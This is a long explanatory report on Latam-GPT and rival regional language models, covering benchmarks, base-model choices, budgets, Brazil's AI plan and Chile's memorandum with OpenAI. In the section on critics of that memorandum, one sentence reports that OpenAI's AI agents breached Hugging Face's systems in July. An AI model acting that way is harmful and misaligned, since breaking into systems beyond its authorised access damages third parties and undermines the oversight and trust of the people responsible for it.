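| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 | 34.5 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 | 15.1 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 | 12.1 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 | 4.1 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 | 4.6 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 | 2.3 |

AI Singapore's gains were largest in the languages Nvidia's model handled worst. In Indonesian, which Nvidia's model already handled fairly well, AI Singapore added only 2.3 points. Spanish is probably closer to Indonesian than to Burmese in this respect, so CENIA may have had little to gain, at least in general command of the language.

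The smaller SEA-LION model, with 30 billion parameters, is less impressive. AI Singapore's summary reports an improvement from 46.06 to 51.57, but 46.06 is the score of an Nvidia model from outside the family SEA-LION started with. Compared with the Nvidia model from the right family, which scored 46.89, SEA-LION gained 4.7 points rather than 5.5, and its Thai score fell slightly. Its knowledge scores in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese fell by four to eight points, which may be another case of forgetting.

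The team finished both sizes by merging its model with one of Nvidia's. Merging combines the parameters of two related models, often by averaging them, and can restore some of the abilities that training has damaged. CENIA could try this with Latam-GPT and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, since both descend from the same base. Merging needs almost no computing, and Araujo's tests would show whether it restored some of the lost mathematical ability while keeping the two points gained on regional facts.

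Changing base models has disadvantages too. Each developer's tokenizer splits text differently, and Nvidia's produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. The model can therefore handle far less Tamil text at once, and processing that text costs more. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer anyway, because replacing it would have meant altering parts of the finished model. The team also used a larger Nvidia model as a teacher, which graded the smaller model's answers token by token. SEA-LION-v4.8 depends heavily on one American company, although the project has shown that it can switch base models.

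Regular releases haven't always come with good documentation. Version 4 still had no technical report in February 2026, according to *OpenSeal*. But AI Singapore runs a public ranking of models for Southeast Asian languages, so people could check how a new version compared with its rivals. For the current ranking, it runs each model eight times and calculates how much the scores could vary by chance. CENIA has the questions for such a ranking in CHOCLO and Trueque, but it has not published Latam-GPT's scores on them.

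### Why four billion Basque tokens were enough

Latxa is the closest comparison for Latam-GPT because it also comes from Llama 3.1 70B. Its makers at the HiTZ research centre used a corpus of 4.2 billion Basque tokens, about a seventieth of CENIA's, and reported large gains in HiTZ's *Latxa-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-v2-FP8*:

| Test in Basque | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, % | First Latxa 3.1, % | Second version, % |
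|---|---|---|---|
| Language proficiency exams | 43.6 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| Trivia | 62.5 | 74.2 | 75.1 |
| Public-service exams | 63.3 | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 89.1 | 91.0 | 90.7 |

Llama's poor Basque explains much of this. If the proficiency questions have four options each, its score of 43.6 per cent is what a model would be expected to get if it could answer about a quarter of them and guessed the rest. By the same calculation, Latxa's second version can answer almost two thirds without guessing.

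Learning a language also takes much less text than learning rare facts. Common Basque verb endings appear on nearly every page, so a few billion tokens repeat them millions of times. Latxa's results fit this explanation, since it gained 30 points on language exams but only 13 on trivia and 10 on public-service exams. CENIA started with a model that already wrote fluent Spanish, so it mostly had to add facts.

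HiTZ started from Llama Instruct, so the table compares Latxa with the model it was built on, which makes the results easier to interpret. Araujo could not make that comparison for Latam-GPT. HiTZ also had tests ready from its earlier work on Basque, and held a public contest in which Latxa came third, behind Claude and GPT-4. But HiTZ reported no scores in English or Spanish and warns that performance in other languages is not guaranteed, so Latxa may have lost as much general ability as Latam-GPT did.

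The work on Latxa took 16,005 chip-hours on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer that European governments share through EuroHPC. At 4 dollars an hour, that would cost about 64,000 dollars, and probably less because the chips are an older type. The Basque and Spanish governments and the EU supported the project. Latxa has the same Llama licence as Latam-GPT, but HiTZ put its own name before "Llama" in the model's title, which the licence does not allow. There is no sign that Meta objected.

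For Latin America, the Basque result is most encouraging for Indigenous languages, because Llama is weak in them and there is more to gain. The obstacle is a shortage of text. The Basque corpus is about 1,750 times as large as the Guaraní portion of Latam-GPT's corpus, which is estimated at 2.4 million tokens. HiTZ drew mainly on Basque newspapers, local media, encyclopedias and blogs, most of which have no Guaraní or Quechua equivalent of similar size.

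### Many countries without a common budget

Brookings considers the cooperation between institutions more remarkable than Latam-GPT's technology, because cross-border projects in the region often stall. Few of the other models required such cooperation. Switzerland and Spain each worked mainly through their own universities and computing centres. SEA-LION serves a region, but it is made in Singapore, and *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists a Singapore affiliation for every author. AI Singapore can change the base model or the release date without asking Indonesia or Vietnam.

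OpenEuroLLM, a joint European project, began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres from several countries. It aims to build a model that covers all the EU's official languages. Its budget is 37.4 million euros, more than 65 times Latam-GPT's first budget, and the EU provides 20.6 million of it. The partners signed a grant agreement with fixed tasks, and the EU can ask for its money back if they do not do the work. Latin America has no comparable authority to collect money from governments and spend it on a shared model. CAF comes closest, but its first contribution was small.

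Even Spain's national project has more formal rules than Latam-GPT. The agreement between the Barcelona centre and the four universities sets out each partner's funding, tasks and deadlines. The University of the Basque Country, for instance, received 1.4 million euros to deliver a synthetic Basque voice by June 2026. CENIA does not appear to have published a similar agreement for its 15 countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether a library in Lima or a university in Montevideo has promised anything beyond the text it has already given.

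This loose arrangement probably helped at the beginning, because CENIA could sign up one library at a time and start training, while a treaty might have taken years. It is a weakness now that upkeep and a second version need funding, since no partner outside Chile has a known obligation to contribute. In practice, Latam-GPT works much like SEA-LION, with one country's centre making the decisions for a region, but it lacks SEA-LION's record of regular releases.

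An African project suggests a cheaper way to begin. In 2024 the South African company Lelapa AI released InkubaLM, a model with only 400 million parameters for five African languages, including Swahili and isiZulu. The company trained it from scratch on about 2.4 billion tokens. By the same rule as before, one pass through that text takes less than 1/20,000 of the computing for Latam-GPT's main run, and a single modern chip could finish it in an afternoon. Such a small model cannot replace ChatGPT, but it can help with narrow tasks such as translation or sorting messages by topic. A Latin American university could afford to train one for Quechua, though finding enough text would be harder than the training itself.

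## Is Latin America building one model or many?

Latin America is building many models. Latam-GPT has contributors in more countries than any other model described here, but Brazil, with a third of the region's people, plans to spend far more on its own programme, and Chile has a second model. No government appears to have made a binding commitment to Latam-GPT, so CENIA can hardly claim to represent the region.

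### Brazil's plan

Brazil's government presented its national AI plan in July 2024, and the final version foresees 23 billion reais of investment through 2028, according to LNCC's *Final Version* (2025), a notice from the national laboratory for scientific computing. That is about 4.4 billion dollars. A breakdown from April 2025 on gov.br, the government's website, lists 54 lines of spending, including these:

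| Budget line | Million reais | Million dollars | Multiple of Latam-GPT's first budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for the goals of Brazil's industrial policy | 9,100 | 1,760 | 3,200 |
| Supercomputer | 1,800 | 350 | 630 |
| Portuguese language model based on national data | 1,100 | 210 | 390 |
| Sovereign cloud | 1,000 | 190 | 350 |
| Research with South America and Africa | 100 | 19 | 35 |

Some of these plans have already changed. In 2025 the government wanted one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. By August 2026 it was aiming for the top ten in AI processing and had set aside about 1 billion reais for the tender, according to China Economic Review's *Brazil splits new supercomputer project between US, China* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Another 1.3 billion will pay for computing in Rio de Janeiro with China's Huawei and iFlytek, mainly to develop large language models.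 The Rio partnership should start in July 2027 and the supercomputer by the end of that year, according to 凤凰网's *巴西投入约23亿雷亚尔加码AI基础设施建设 中国企业华为、科大讯飞参与合作* (2026), a Chinese version of the same story.

Brazil wants the tendered machine to be "free of any single supplier", in the words of The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026). That may be hard to achieve, since unnamed officials expect the American company Nvidia to win. But Brazil also has a Chinese partnership in Rio, so it could lose one supplier and still have much of its new computing. LNCC's (2026) tender terms also require bidders to make measurable commitments to transfer technology, train Brazilian staff and help develop a national set of AI software.

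The Brazilian Report warned in early October that the next president could undo the project. That risk has fallen because Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, whose government launched the plan, won re-election on 25 October (Terra's *Lula diz ter derrotado a ‘mentira’, exalta juventude e fala em regulação* (2026)).

Even with this money, Brazil will not be self-sufficient. Romes Heriberto de Araújo, a software engineering professor in Brazil, called that aim an illusion in an interview for *Infraestrutura ainda é desafio para soberania digital* (Strickland and Borges, 2026). In his view, the sovereignty Brazil can achieve consists of models adapted to Portuguese, national control of data, the ability to audit and regulate, and skilled people. CENIA's supporters want much the same things. Araújo also points out that Brazil's health, farming and climate records are scattered across incompatible systems,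 a problem that a supercomputer will not fix.

### Sabiá-4 and Brazilian law

The Brazilian startup Maritaca AI already sells access to its Sabiá models through a programming interface, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of national models. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes a method similar to CENIA's. The company took a general-purpose model, which the report does not name, and trained it further on Portuguese text and Brazilian legal documents. Software filtered these documents, scored their relevance and rewrote some of them to make the information easier for the model to learn.

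Next, the team trained the model on long documents so that it could handle 128,000 tokens at once, roughly 800 pages by the measure García used for Spanish. It then used supervised fine-tuning on conversations, code, legal tasks and the use of other software. Finally, it trained the model on preferred answers, a stage CENIA seems to have skipped in version 1.0. Maritaca did all this on Google's chips in Google's cloud.

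The team compared Sabiá-4 with its predecessor and with foreign models. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores below are for the "high" settings:

| Test, in Portuguese | Sabiá-3.1 | Sabiá-4 | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of federal laws, % | 77.8 | 97.4 | 65.9 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| Written exam for lawyers, out of 10 | 7.21 | 7.49 | 6.33 | 8.73 | 8.90 |
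| Written exam for judges, out of 10 | 4.97 | 5.08 | 4.52 | 6.99 | 7.48 |
| Thirteen multiple-choice exams, % | 82.4 | 86.6 | 82.0 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| Tasks using other software, % | 43.1 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 85.7 | 90.1 |

Sabiá-4 gets 2.6 per cent of questions on federal laws wrong, compared with 11.4 per cent for Gemini. Each question requires matching an excerpt to one of five laws, or a law to one of five excerpts. Maritaca wrote the test and had not published it when the report appeared, so outsiders could not check the result. Training on the laws themselves is fair, though, since law students study them too.

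This knowledge helped little with the harder work in the written exams. Sabiá-4 improved on its predecessor by almost 20 points in recognising laws, but by only 0.3 points out of 10 in the lawyers' exam and 0.1 in the judges'. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro drafted better documents despite knowing the laws less well. A court clerk who needs to find the source of a passage might choose Sabiá-4, while a judge who wants a draft ruling would probably do better with Gemini and a searchable copy of the law.

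Maritaca's cheaper model, Sabiazinho-4, has a stronger case. Among five models in its price range, it came first in all three law tests and in conversation, out of seven tests in total. In conversation, it won 66 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o, while the larger Sabiá-4 won only 54 per cent. Laitz and colleagues do not explain this odd result, so the conversation scores deserve less weight.

Nobody appears to have compared Sabiá-4 with Latam-GPT. Araujo tested Latam-GPT only in Spanish, and Maritaca's report covers only Portuguese. For now, the choice between them may depend more on access than on performance. A Brazilian hospital can download Latam-GPT and keep patients' questions on its own machines, but Maritaca mentions no plan to publish Sabiá-4's weights.

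### PatagonIA and WideLabs

Chile's second model, PatagonIA, specialises in Chilean Spanish. According to UANDES, a Chilean university, the Chilean engineering institute ISCI made it with the Brazilian company WideLabs, using Oracle's data centres in Chile and Nvidia's chips. Its makers also promote it for long legal documents.

On LatamQA, the multiple-choice test of regional culture, PatagonIA scored 82.0 per cent on Spanish-speaking Latin America, below Mistral-medium's 83.9 but slightly above GPT-4.1-mini's 81.5. Karmim and colleagues write that PatagonIA outperforms neither model, which contradicts their own table, although the half-point lead over GPT-4.1-mini could easily be chance. PatagonIA scored higher on Spain, at 86.9 per cent, so specialising in Chilean Spanish did not remove the usual gap between Spain and Latin America. It might do better on a test of Chilean slang.

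WideLabs connects several of the region's projects. It helped make PatagonIA, is working with a Mexican company on Indigenous languages, and sells its own model, Amazônia IA, in Brazil. Queiroz reports in *WideLabs questiona IA soberana do Serpro, mas usa parceria com Oracle* that the Brazilian science minister called Amazônia IA the first "genuinely Brazilian" AI product. In August 2024 WideLabs's chief executive, Nelson Leoni, acknowledged that the company had adapted existing models, but it would not identify them. CENIA has been more open about what it adapted, as Meta's licence requires.

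| Model | Made by | Starting point | American suppliers of computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT | CENIA and partners | Llama 3.1 70B | Amazon, later Microsoft | Free weights |
| Sabiá-4 | Maritaca AI, Brazil | Unnamed general model | Google | Paid |
| Amazônia IA | WideLabs, Brazil | Unnamed existing models | Oracle, Nvidia | Oracle's marketplace |
| PatagonIA | ISCI, Chile, with WideLabs | Unknown | Oracle, Nvidia | Unknown |

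Having four models therefore offers less protection than it might seem. If Google closed Maritaca's account, the other three would keep working, but a U.S. government order to all American cloud companies could disrupt all four.

Brazil has several more projects. In June 2026 Serpro, the federal government's computing company, chose MeetKai Brasil for work on sovereign AI (Rosso (2026), in *MeetKai Brasil é escolhida pelo Serpro para desenvolver soluções de IA soberana*). WideLabs had also competed for Serpro's platform. *Manacá-1B* (2026) presents a small, open Brazilian Portuguese model that others can reproduce. In November the Federal University of Goiás released Lumi, a 4-billion-parameter model that companies can adapt with their own data, according to Del Carmen (2026), in *Startups*. At 16 bits per parameter, Lumi's weights would take up about 8 gigabytes, compared with Latam-GPT's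 140, so a small firm could run it on one ordinary graphics card.

### Uruguay, Mexico, Colombia and Argentina

Uruguay has chosen specialised models. Its National AI Centre opened on 7 September 2026 and plans language models for areas such as health, farming and education (Barrios (2026), in *Centro Nacional de IA busca generar “conocimiento profundo”*). The centre's director, Diego Garagorry, compares it to an Institut Pasteur for AI because it is meant to connect universities, the state and industry. He says Uruguay does not intend to compete on scale. The centre could build on Latam-GPT, but a smaller, newer model might suit it better.

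Mexico has the second-largest number of AI companies in CENIA's regional index, despite having few chips, El Economista reports. In one private project there, Monarca Lab is training an Indigenous-language model with WideLabs. The model addresses a need that Latam-GPT has not met.

Colombia's debate about military AI has concentrated on rules. *Qué debe aprender Colombia de Brasil en materia de soberanía tecnológica* (Arias Rivera, 2026) reports that Congress is discussing bills to regulate the armed forces' use of AI and restrict its role in lethal decisions. Arias Rivera argues that such laws will achieve little if the army buys closed foreign systems that no Colombian authority can inspect. He wants the country to develop its own military software, just as it already builds patrol boats and training aircraft. Latam-GPT could not meet this need, because Meta's use policy forbids military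 uses.

A country can take part in Latam-GPT without its government choosing it as a national strategy. Argentina has moved closer to Washington by joining the Kyoto Vision, the White House initiative on AI for science, but an Argentine foundation, Vía Libre, was one of Latam-GPT's early partners.

### What the 15 countries gave

The partners contributed mostly text. Rivero puts the total at 2.6 million documents from 20 Latin American countries and Spain. Launch coverage attributed about 685,000 of these to Brazil, 385,000 to Mexico and 325,000 to Spain. On these figures, Brazil would account for 26 per cent of the documents, somewhat less than its share of the region's population. Spain would account for 12 per cent, although it is outside the region and already better represented in existing models.

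Document counts are a crude measure. If the project's eight terabytes were all plain text, the average document would be as long as five books, so the data probably includes scanned pages or counts whole collections as single documents. The counts also don't show how many tokens from each country remained after filtering.

No one has published a count by country of the project's more than 200 collaborators. The known cash came from CENIA and the development bank CAF. Because governments own most of CAF, several countries paid a little indirectly. No country outside Chile appears to have contributed directly from its own budget.

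The formal alliances Soto counted are with institutions. An agreement with a library can bind the library to the terms on which it provided its text, but it does not oblige the country's government to pay for version 2.0. Latam-GPT's claim to represent 15 countries is therefore based on where its contributors work.

### The fibre-optic ring

Rivero warns that Latam-GPT could end up like the fibre-optic network that the South American bloc UNASUR announced in 2009. He blames the network's failure on political disagreements, a shortage of money and UNASUR's collapse in 2019.

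The two projects respond differently when a partner drops out. Suppose the network was a ring with one section for each of UNASUR's 12 members, and each government had a 90 per cent chance of finishing its section, whatever the others did. The chance of a complete ring would be:

0.9¹² = 0.28

The cables would still connect everyone if one section were missing, though without a backup route, but the ring would break into separate pieces if two or more were missing. The chance of that is 34 per cent. If instead 15 countries each had a 90 per cent chance of supplying text for a model, one or two would probably fail to deliver. CENIA could still train the model, but it would contain less information about those countries.

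Research centres also need less political agreement to collaborate than governments do. CENIA can work with a university in Caracas and another in Buenos Aires even if the presidents of Venezuela and Argentina are not on speaking terms. CENIA has also already released a working model, whereas UNASUR's members never built their network.

But the UNASUR precedent still applies to maintaining the model. UNASUR collapsed because it lost several of the many governments it depended on. Latam-GPT depends heavily on one centre, CENIA in Chile, so a change of priorities there could matter more than the departure of ten partners. Rivero asks whether governments will keep supporting shared projects through changes of power. The answer will probably come when CENIA needs money for a second version.

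### How much duplication is wasteful?

Training several models is relatively inexpensive. Four more runs like Latam-GPT's main one would cost about 1.4 million dollars, under 1 per cent of what Brazil plans to spend on its Portuguese model alone. Supercomputers cost far more to duplicate, and so do engineering teams, since engineers cannot work on two models at once. Each new project may also have to clean the same web pages and negotiate with the same archives.

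Building several models also lets the region find out which approach works. Maritaca concentrated on law, and its new model scored almost 20 points higher in that subject than its previous one. CENIA covered the whole region, and its model scored only two points higher than Llama Instruct on regional facts. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, and Maritaca may have changed its base model between versions. Still, the results favour Uruguay's plan for specialised models over building another general one.

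Teams can learn from each other only if they publish enough to compare. Maritaca could test Latam-GPT on its 13 Brazilian exams and provide the model's first scores in Portuguese, and CENIA could give Brazilian developers the corpus it has promised. This work would not need a new treaty, since Brazil has already budgeted 100 million reais for research with South America and Africa. Spending a tenth of that on shared texts and tests would provide three and a half times Latam-GPT's first budget.

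## Did Chile's next government keep to the sovereignty case?

José Antonio Kast's government still talks about sovereignty, but the AI policies it has announced rely on foreign companies. Kast took office 29 days after Boric launched Latam-GPT. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, has prepared a looser AI law than Boric's and signed an agreement with OpenAI. 24 Horas' *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica para modernizar servicios públicos* (2026) reported that after the signing she called Chileans "creators of sovereign technology".

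Some of Lincolao's reasoning resembles CENIA's. In a September interview, she said that Latin America was adopting AI but not creating it. She argued that people who create a technology understand its risks better, so a country that creates none can only worry about "risks created by others" (Grupo de Diarios América's *Es importante que Chile cree tecnología* (2026)). Durán had made nearly the same argument for Latam-GPT, saying that nobody can regulate what they do not understand. Lincolao shares the project's interest in skills and in local companies, but her published remarks on these agreements say much less about how models represent the region or what Chile would do if a supplier withdrew.

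### Replacing Boric's AI bill

Boric's government sent its AI bill to Congress in 2024. The bill follows the European Union in sorting AI systems by risk and setting duties for each level, according to Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*. Peru already has a similar law, which classes AI that helps decide whom to hire or dismiss as high risk, so a company that uses it must keep records and have a person oversee it.

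Lincolao called Boric's bill "incongruent" and objected to its European emphasis on preventing risks and banning uses. At the end of August the government planned to replace the whole text within days. The new text would be closer to practice in the United States or Singapore, which the government sees as better at attracting investment and innovation (T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026)). Five weeks later Lincolao was still preparing the new version, which would be more flexible and have no risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026).

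The two versions have more in common than this suggests. Lincolao wants "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI under supervision, but Boric's bill already had them by June. She also wants the state to evaluate frontier models, the most capable ones, but did not say in the September interview who would test them or what would happen to a model that failed.

The case for fewer obligations is reasonable. Andrea Saffie, a Santiago lawyer, told Deslandes that European-style duties on testing, documentation and incident reports can overstretch small companies and regulators with few resources, and push innovation into the informal sector. Latam-GPT's intended users include such companies. But a law with risk categories could require developers to add the controls that the model card calls for in health, education and justice. Without those categories, a hospital would depend more on its contract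 and on existing laws. José Montalva argues in El Mostrador's *El Gobierno ya eligió su camino en la IA* (2026) that the government has chosen faster adoption and lighter rules and should also state the limits.

Both versions borrow from abroad, and Chile's Congress would decide on either. The dispute is therefore more about caution than about sovereignty.

### What the ministry and OpenAI agreed

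Lincolao and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a three-page memorandum in San Francisco on 16 November. The newspaper El Mercurio saw the document and described it in *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026), available through Grupo de Diarios América. Chile is the first Latin American country in the company's "OpenAI for Countries" programme, which ten other countries had already joined, including South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom.

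The memorandum has three parts, according to CNN Chile's *Ministra Lincolao y CEO de OpenAI firman acuerdo* (2026). Civil servants would receive training suited to their jobs. This could cover how to check an AI's answers and protect sensitive information. The science ministry would explore using AI in its own administration. Startups would get mentoring and access to OpenAI's technology. A joint committee is to meet monthly, and the partners will judge success by time saved, the quality of services and users' satisfaction.

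The agreement does not require Chile to buy anything, or OpenAI to invest or build data centres there. The first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay if they commission specific projects (El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026)). Lincolao has said any purchase would go through a public tender. OpenAI gains regular contact with the ministry, which could help it win a tender, and the products under consideration are OpenAI's, including ChatGPT Edu and the programming tool Codex.

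It was Lincolao's second AI agreement in a week. The first, signed in New York, was with ElevenLabs, an artificial voice company. ElevenLabs offers Chilean startups technical support and up to 44 million credits on its platform over 12 months, according to Olmos (2026), in *Ministerio de Ciencia y Tecnología firma acuerdo*. Lincolao expects 185 startups to benefit. It is unclear whether each startup can get 44 million credits or whether they all share that total, which would give each about 238,000 at most.

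### Better services or another dependency?

The government mainly argues that people deal with slow public offices now and AI could help soon. Eduardo Cretton, a deputy from the right-wing party UDI, compared the Chilean state to a pedal-powered tank that sends residents from one office to another without solving their problems. Patricio Cofré, who leads data and AI at the consultancy EY, told El Mercurio that training civil servants could lead to simpler procedures if the data rules are clear and the results measurable. His firm could benefit from more government AI projects, but his argument is sound. Latam-GPT can't give civil servants similar help until somebody builds an application with it.

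In a letter to El Mercurio, Lincolao rejected the charge of dependence. She said the ministry was working with several partners to strengthen Chile's own abilities, and that what people develop in Chile should stay there (CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026)). She wrote that adopting AI "cannot mean handing over Chileans' data".

Personal data is the critics' main worry. Gael Yeomans, who leads the left-wing Frente Amplio, accused Lincolao of signing behind the country's back without making clear how the state would protect personal data. As Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) points out, the memorandum does not give OpenAI access to state databases. It leaves the terms for handling data to later contracts. In the same report, the researcher Claudia López warned that those contracts could concentrate citizens' information with one supplier.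 El Mostrador's column *Ministra Lincolao, muéstrenos lo que firmó* (2026) adds that a government can leave a memorandum but cannot take back personal data it has already shared.

Critics also objected to the choice of OpenAI and to how the ministry made it. Flavio Salazar, Boric's first science minister, called the agreement a risk to digital sovereignty and premature, because Chile had not yet approved its AI and data protection laws (Buitrago (2026), in *¿Ciencia para Chile o para las grandes tecnológicas?*). The AI law had not been approved, but Chile had published a new data protection law in December 2024, due to take effect in December 2026. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who won Chile's national prize for applied science, asked whether the country wanted to depend on "a company with so little ethics". On the day of the signing, California's attorney general sued OpenAI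 over alleged safety failures. In July, the company's AI agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts Latam-GPT's weights.

The memorandum also contains confidentiality terms, according to El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026). Jaime Araya, an opposition deputy, asked the Contraloría, which checks the legality of government acts, whether Lincolao had the power to sign. In a document dated 18 November, the Contraloría gave the ministry ten working days to reply (24 Horas' *Contraloría oficia a Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI y pide antecedentes* (2026)). The deadline passed in early December, and the Contraloría does not appear to have announced a decision by 5 December.

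### Can a state buy American AI and stay sovereign?

It can, to a degree, if it is able to leave. Critics who say that any American supplier rules out sovereignty would have to reject Latam-GPT too, since the model is based on Llama and runs in Microsoft's cloud. What matters is how much it would cost an agency to change supplier, because that cost limits how far the current one can raise its price:

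highest price before leaving = rival's price + (cost of switching / years of the new contract)

Suppose a benefits office could get an equally good service from a rival for 100,000 dollars a year on a three-year contract, but retraining staff, moving records and testing everything again would add a one-time cost of 150,000. OpenAI could charge up to 150,000 a year before the office would save money by switching. If the office had kept its records in a standard format and trained its staff on several companies' tools, switching might cost only 30,000, and the limit would fall to 110,000 a year.

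The first stage is free, but each month of training on one company's products may raise the later cost of switching. A tender does not fully solve this problem, because staff who already know ChatGPT would need less retraining, which could let OpenAI offer a lower total cost than its rivals. The ministry could reduce this advantage by teaching skills that apply to any model, such as checking answers against documents, and by requiring every supplier to let agencies export their records.

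Switching to another American company would not help if the US government ordered all of them to stop service. For essential services, an agency would also need a model on computers it controls, and would have to test it before an emergency. Latam-GPT could fill that role, though Google's Gemma would probably be better. The agency could use the same model to process confidential files, as an Apertus tool does in the Swiss canton of Ticino, and use OpenAI's service for public information.

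Lincolao's agreement does not rule out any of this. OpenAI, too, says the agreement contains no commitment to buy, according to BioBioChile's *OpenAI explica acuerdo con Chile firmado por Lincolao* (2026). Its effect on sovereignty will depend on contracts that do not yet exist.

### Public money after Boric

It is unclear how much the Chilean state has paid for Latam-GPT under Kast. Boric's government drew up the 2026 budget, so the 2027 budget is the first to reflect Kast's priorities. The reports on Lincolao's agreements give no figure for CENIA for 2026 or 2027. El Mercurio, CNN Chile and 24 Horas did not mention Latam-GPT in their reports on the OpenAI signing, and Lincolao does not appear to have said publicly what she plans for the model. This does not show that the government has cut its support, since CENIA could receive public money without a budget line for Latam-GPT.

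Once Microsoft's credit runs out, the project would need a fairly small sum to continue. About half a million dollars would pay for another training run like the first and a year of running one copy of the model, but not for salaries or failed runs.

The project may also suffer from the disorder in the science ministry, one of its original backers. On 19 November, Kast accepted the resignation of the undersecretary, Carolina Rossi, after weeks of disagreement with Lincolao over staff dismissals. Rossi's predecessor had left in May, also after differences with the minister, CNN Chile reported. The government's spokesman, Gonzalo Arenas, admitted that the ministry had not worked as the government expected. This turmoil could make it hard to negotiate a second version of Latam-GPT with 15 countries, even if the minister liked the project.

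### Who uses Latam-GPT?

CENIA and its partners have announced several uses of Latam-GPT, but the evidence of people relying on it is thin.

| Use | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service for airlines and shops | Digevo announced it at the launch | Announced |
| Municipal services | CENIA's 2025 index mentioned 15 projects that drew on the model "directly or indirectly" | Unclear |
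| Education, public services and health | CENIA plans case studies with Microsoft | Planned in October 2026 |
| Copuchat, a public chat | It collected questions for the Trueque test over six months | Worked, but probably not with version 1.0 |
| Hosting by Featherless | Developers can use the model without their own chips | Available; number of users unknown |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | 891 shown in late July 2026 | Working, but the purpose is unknown |

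None of these announcements names a school, court or hospital that uses the model. The index appeared months before CENIA finished version 1.0, so the municipal projects cannot have started with that version. They may have used an early trial version, or only the project's data or advice.

Copuchat is the best evidence that ordinary people have used something the project made. The team kept about 2,000 questions after cleaning, or about 11 for each day of collection. That seems low for a popular service, though the team may have discarded many more conversations. Araujo was already using the questions in June 2026, days or weeks after the weights came out, so most users must have chatted with an earlier version or a different model.

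The download figure is also hard to interpret. Hugging Face normally counts downloads from the previous 30 days, so 891 probably leaves out the first four weeks after the release, when interest was probably highest. Nor does it measure the number of users, since one developer can download a model several times and a single copy on a company's server can serve thousands of people. On the same day, LatamGPT's page showed about 1,980 downloads for Wayra, the project's small tool for scoring text, more than twice the model's figure. Wayra runs on an ordinary laptop, which may explain much of the difference.

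## Would the money do more if spent on something other than a model?

If the aim is for AI to get more facts about Latin America right, the money would probably do more elsewhere. In one experiment, a small model that could look up Wikipedia articles made 83 per cent fewer mistakes about Latin American culture than the same model without them. Latam-GPT made about 3 per cent fewer mistakes than Llama Instruct on CHOCLO. The experiment overstates the benefit of looking up articles, but probably not by enough to change which approach does better. A better reason to train a model is that its builders learn from doing it.

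### What adaptation costs a large company

Rivero bases his objection on economies of scale. Adapting a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million:

cost per user = cost of adapting the model / number of users + cost of answering that user's questions

CENIA's main training run cost about 360,000 dollars. A company with 50 million users in the region could spend the same amount at less than one cent per user. If 10,000 people used applications built on Latam-GPT, the training would have cost 36 dollars per user. Rivero therefore thinks any advantage Latam-GPT has could be short-lived.

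But even if a company can adapt its product cheaply, it may not do so unless it expects to gain customers or make existing ones happier, and few Chileans would cancel a subscription because a chatbot knew little about the siege of Chillán. Rivero accepts this for Indigenous languages, which he thinks global platforms would probably never give enough attention. His objection is therefore stronger against another general model in Spanish than against one in Mapudungun, which Latam-GPT does not officially support.

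Freddy Vega, founder of the online education company Platzi, wants governments to build US models into national software instead of replicating them (Durán San Juan, 2026, *Freddy Vega de Platzi, revela cómo la IA ayudará a superar problemas*). That could help local software firms earn money from AI, but it would not protect them if a supplier withdrew its model.

### Do data last longer than models?

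In the first version of his post, Araujo predicted that newer models would overtake Latam-GPT "within months". He called a regional model a multi-million-dollar bet that leading laboratories could match with a day's computing. In the revised post, he leaves out that comparison but still asks whether the region needs to train a model or curate data that can improve any model.

Model weights age quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, and both groups keep improving. CENIA built Latam-GPT from Llama 3.1 70B, which was already 22 months old when CENIA published the new model.

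A benchmark may no longer be useful in ten years, whereas a court ruling from 1998 still will be. CHOCLO's questions and answers are public, so a developer could train a model on them, even by accident, and the model's score would then mean little. CENIA could avoid this by keeping part of its next test secret.

Another weakness in Araujo's argument is that other developers might gain little from training on the same corpus. Latam-GPT trained on 297 billion tokens and scored only two points higher than Llama Instruct on CHOCLO. The texts may be more useful if a model retrieves them when someone asks a question than if it is trained on them.

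### Looking up the answer

Consulting texts in this way is called retrieval. Software searches a collection for passages related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model keeps what it learned in training.

*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tested this on part of LatamQA, the multiple-choice test of regional culture. Karmim and Barrière had helped create LatamQA, and Barrière also has a post at CENIA. The test used 5,848 questions, each based on a different Spanish Wikipedia article on a subject such as music, film, food or crafts. The researchers had a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 answer them because they wanted a model that did not already know most of the answers.

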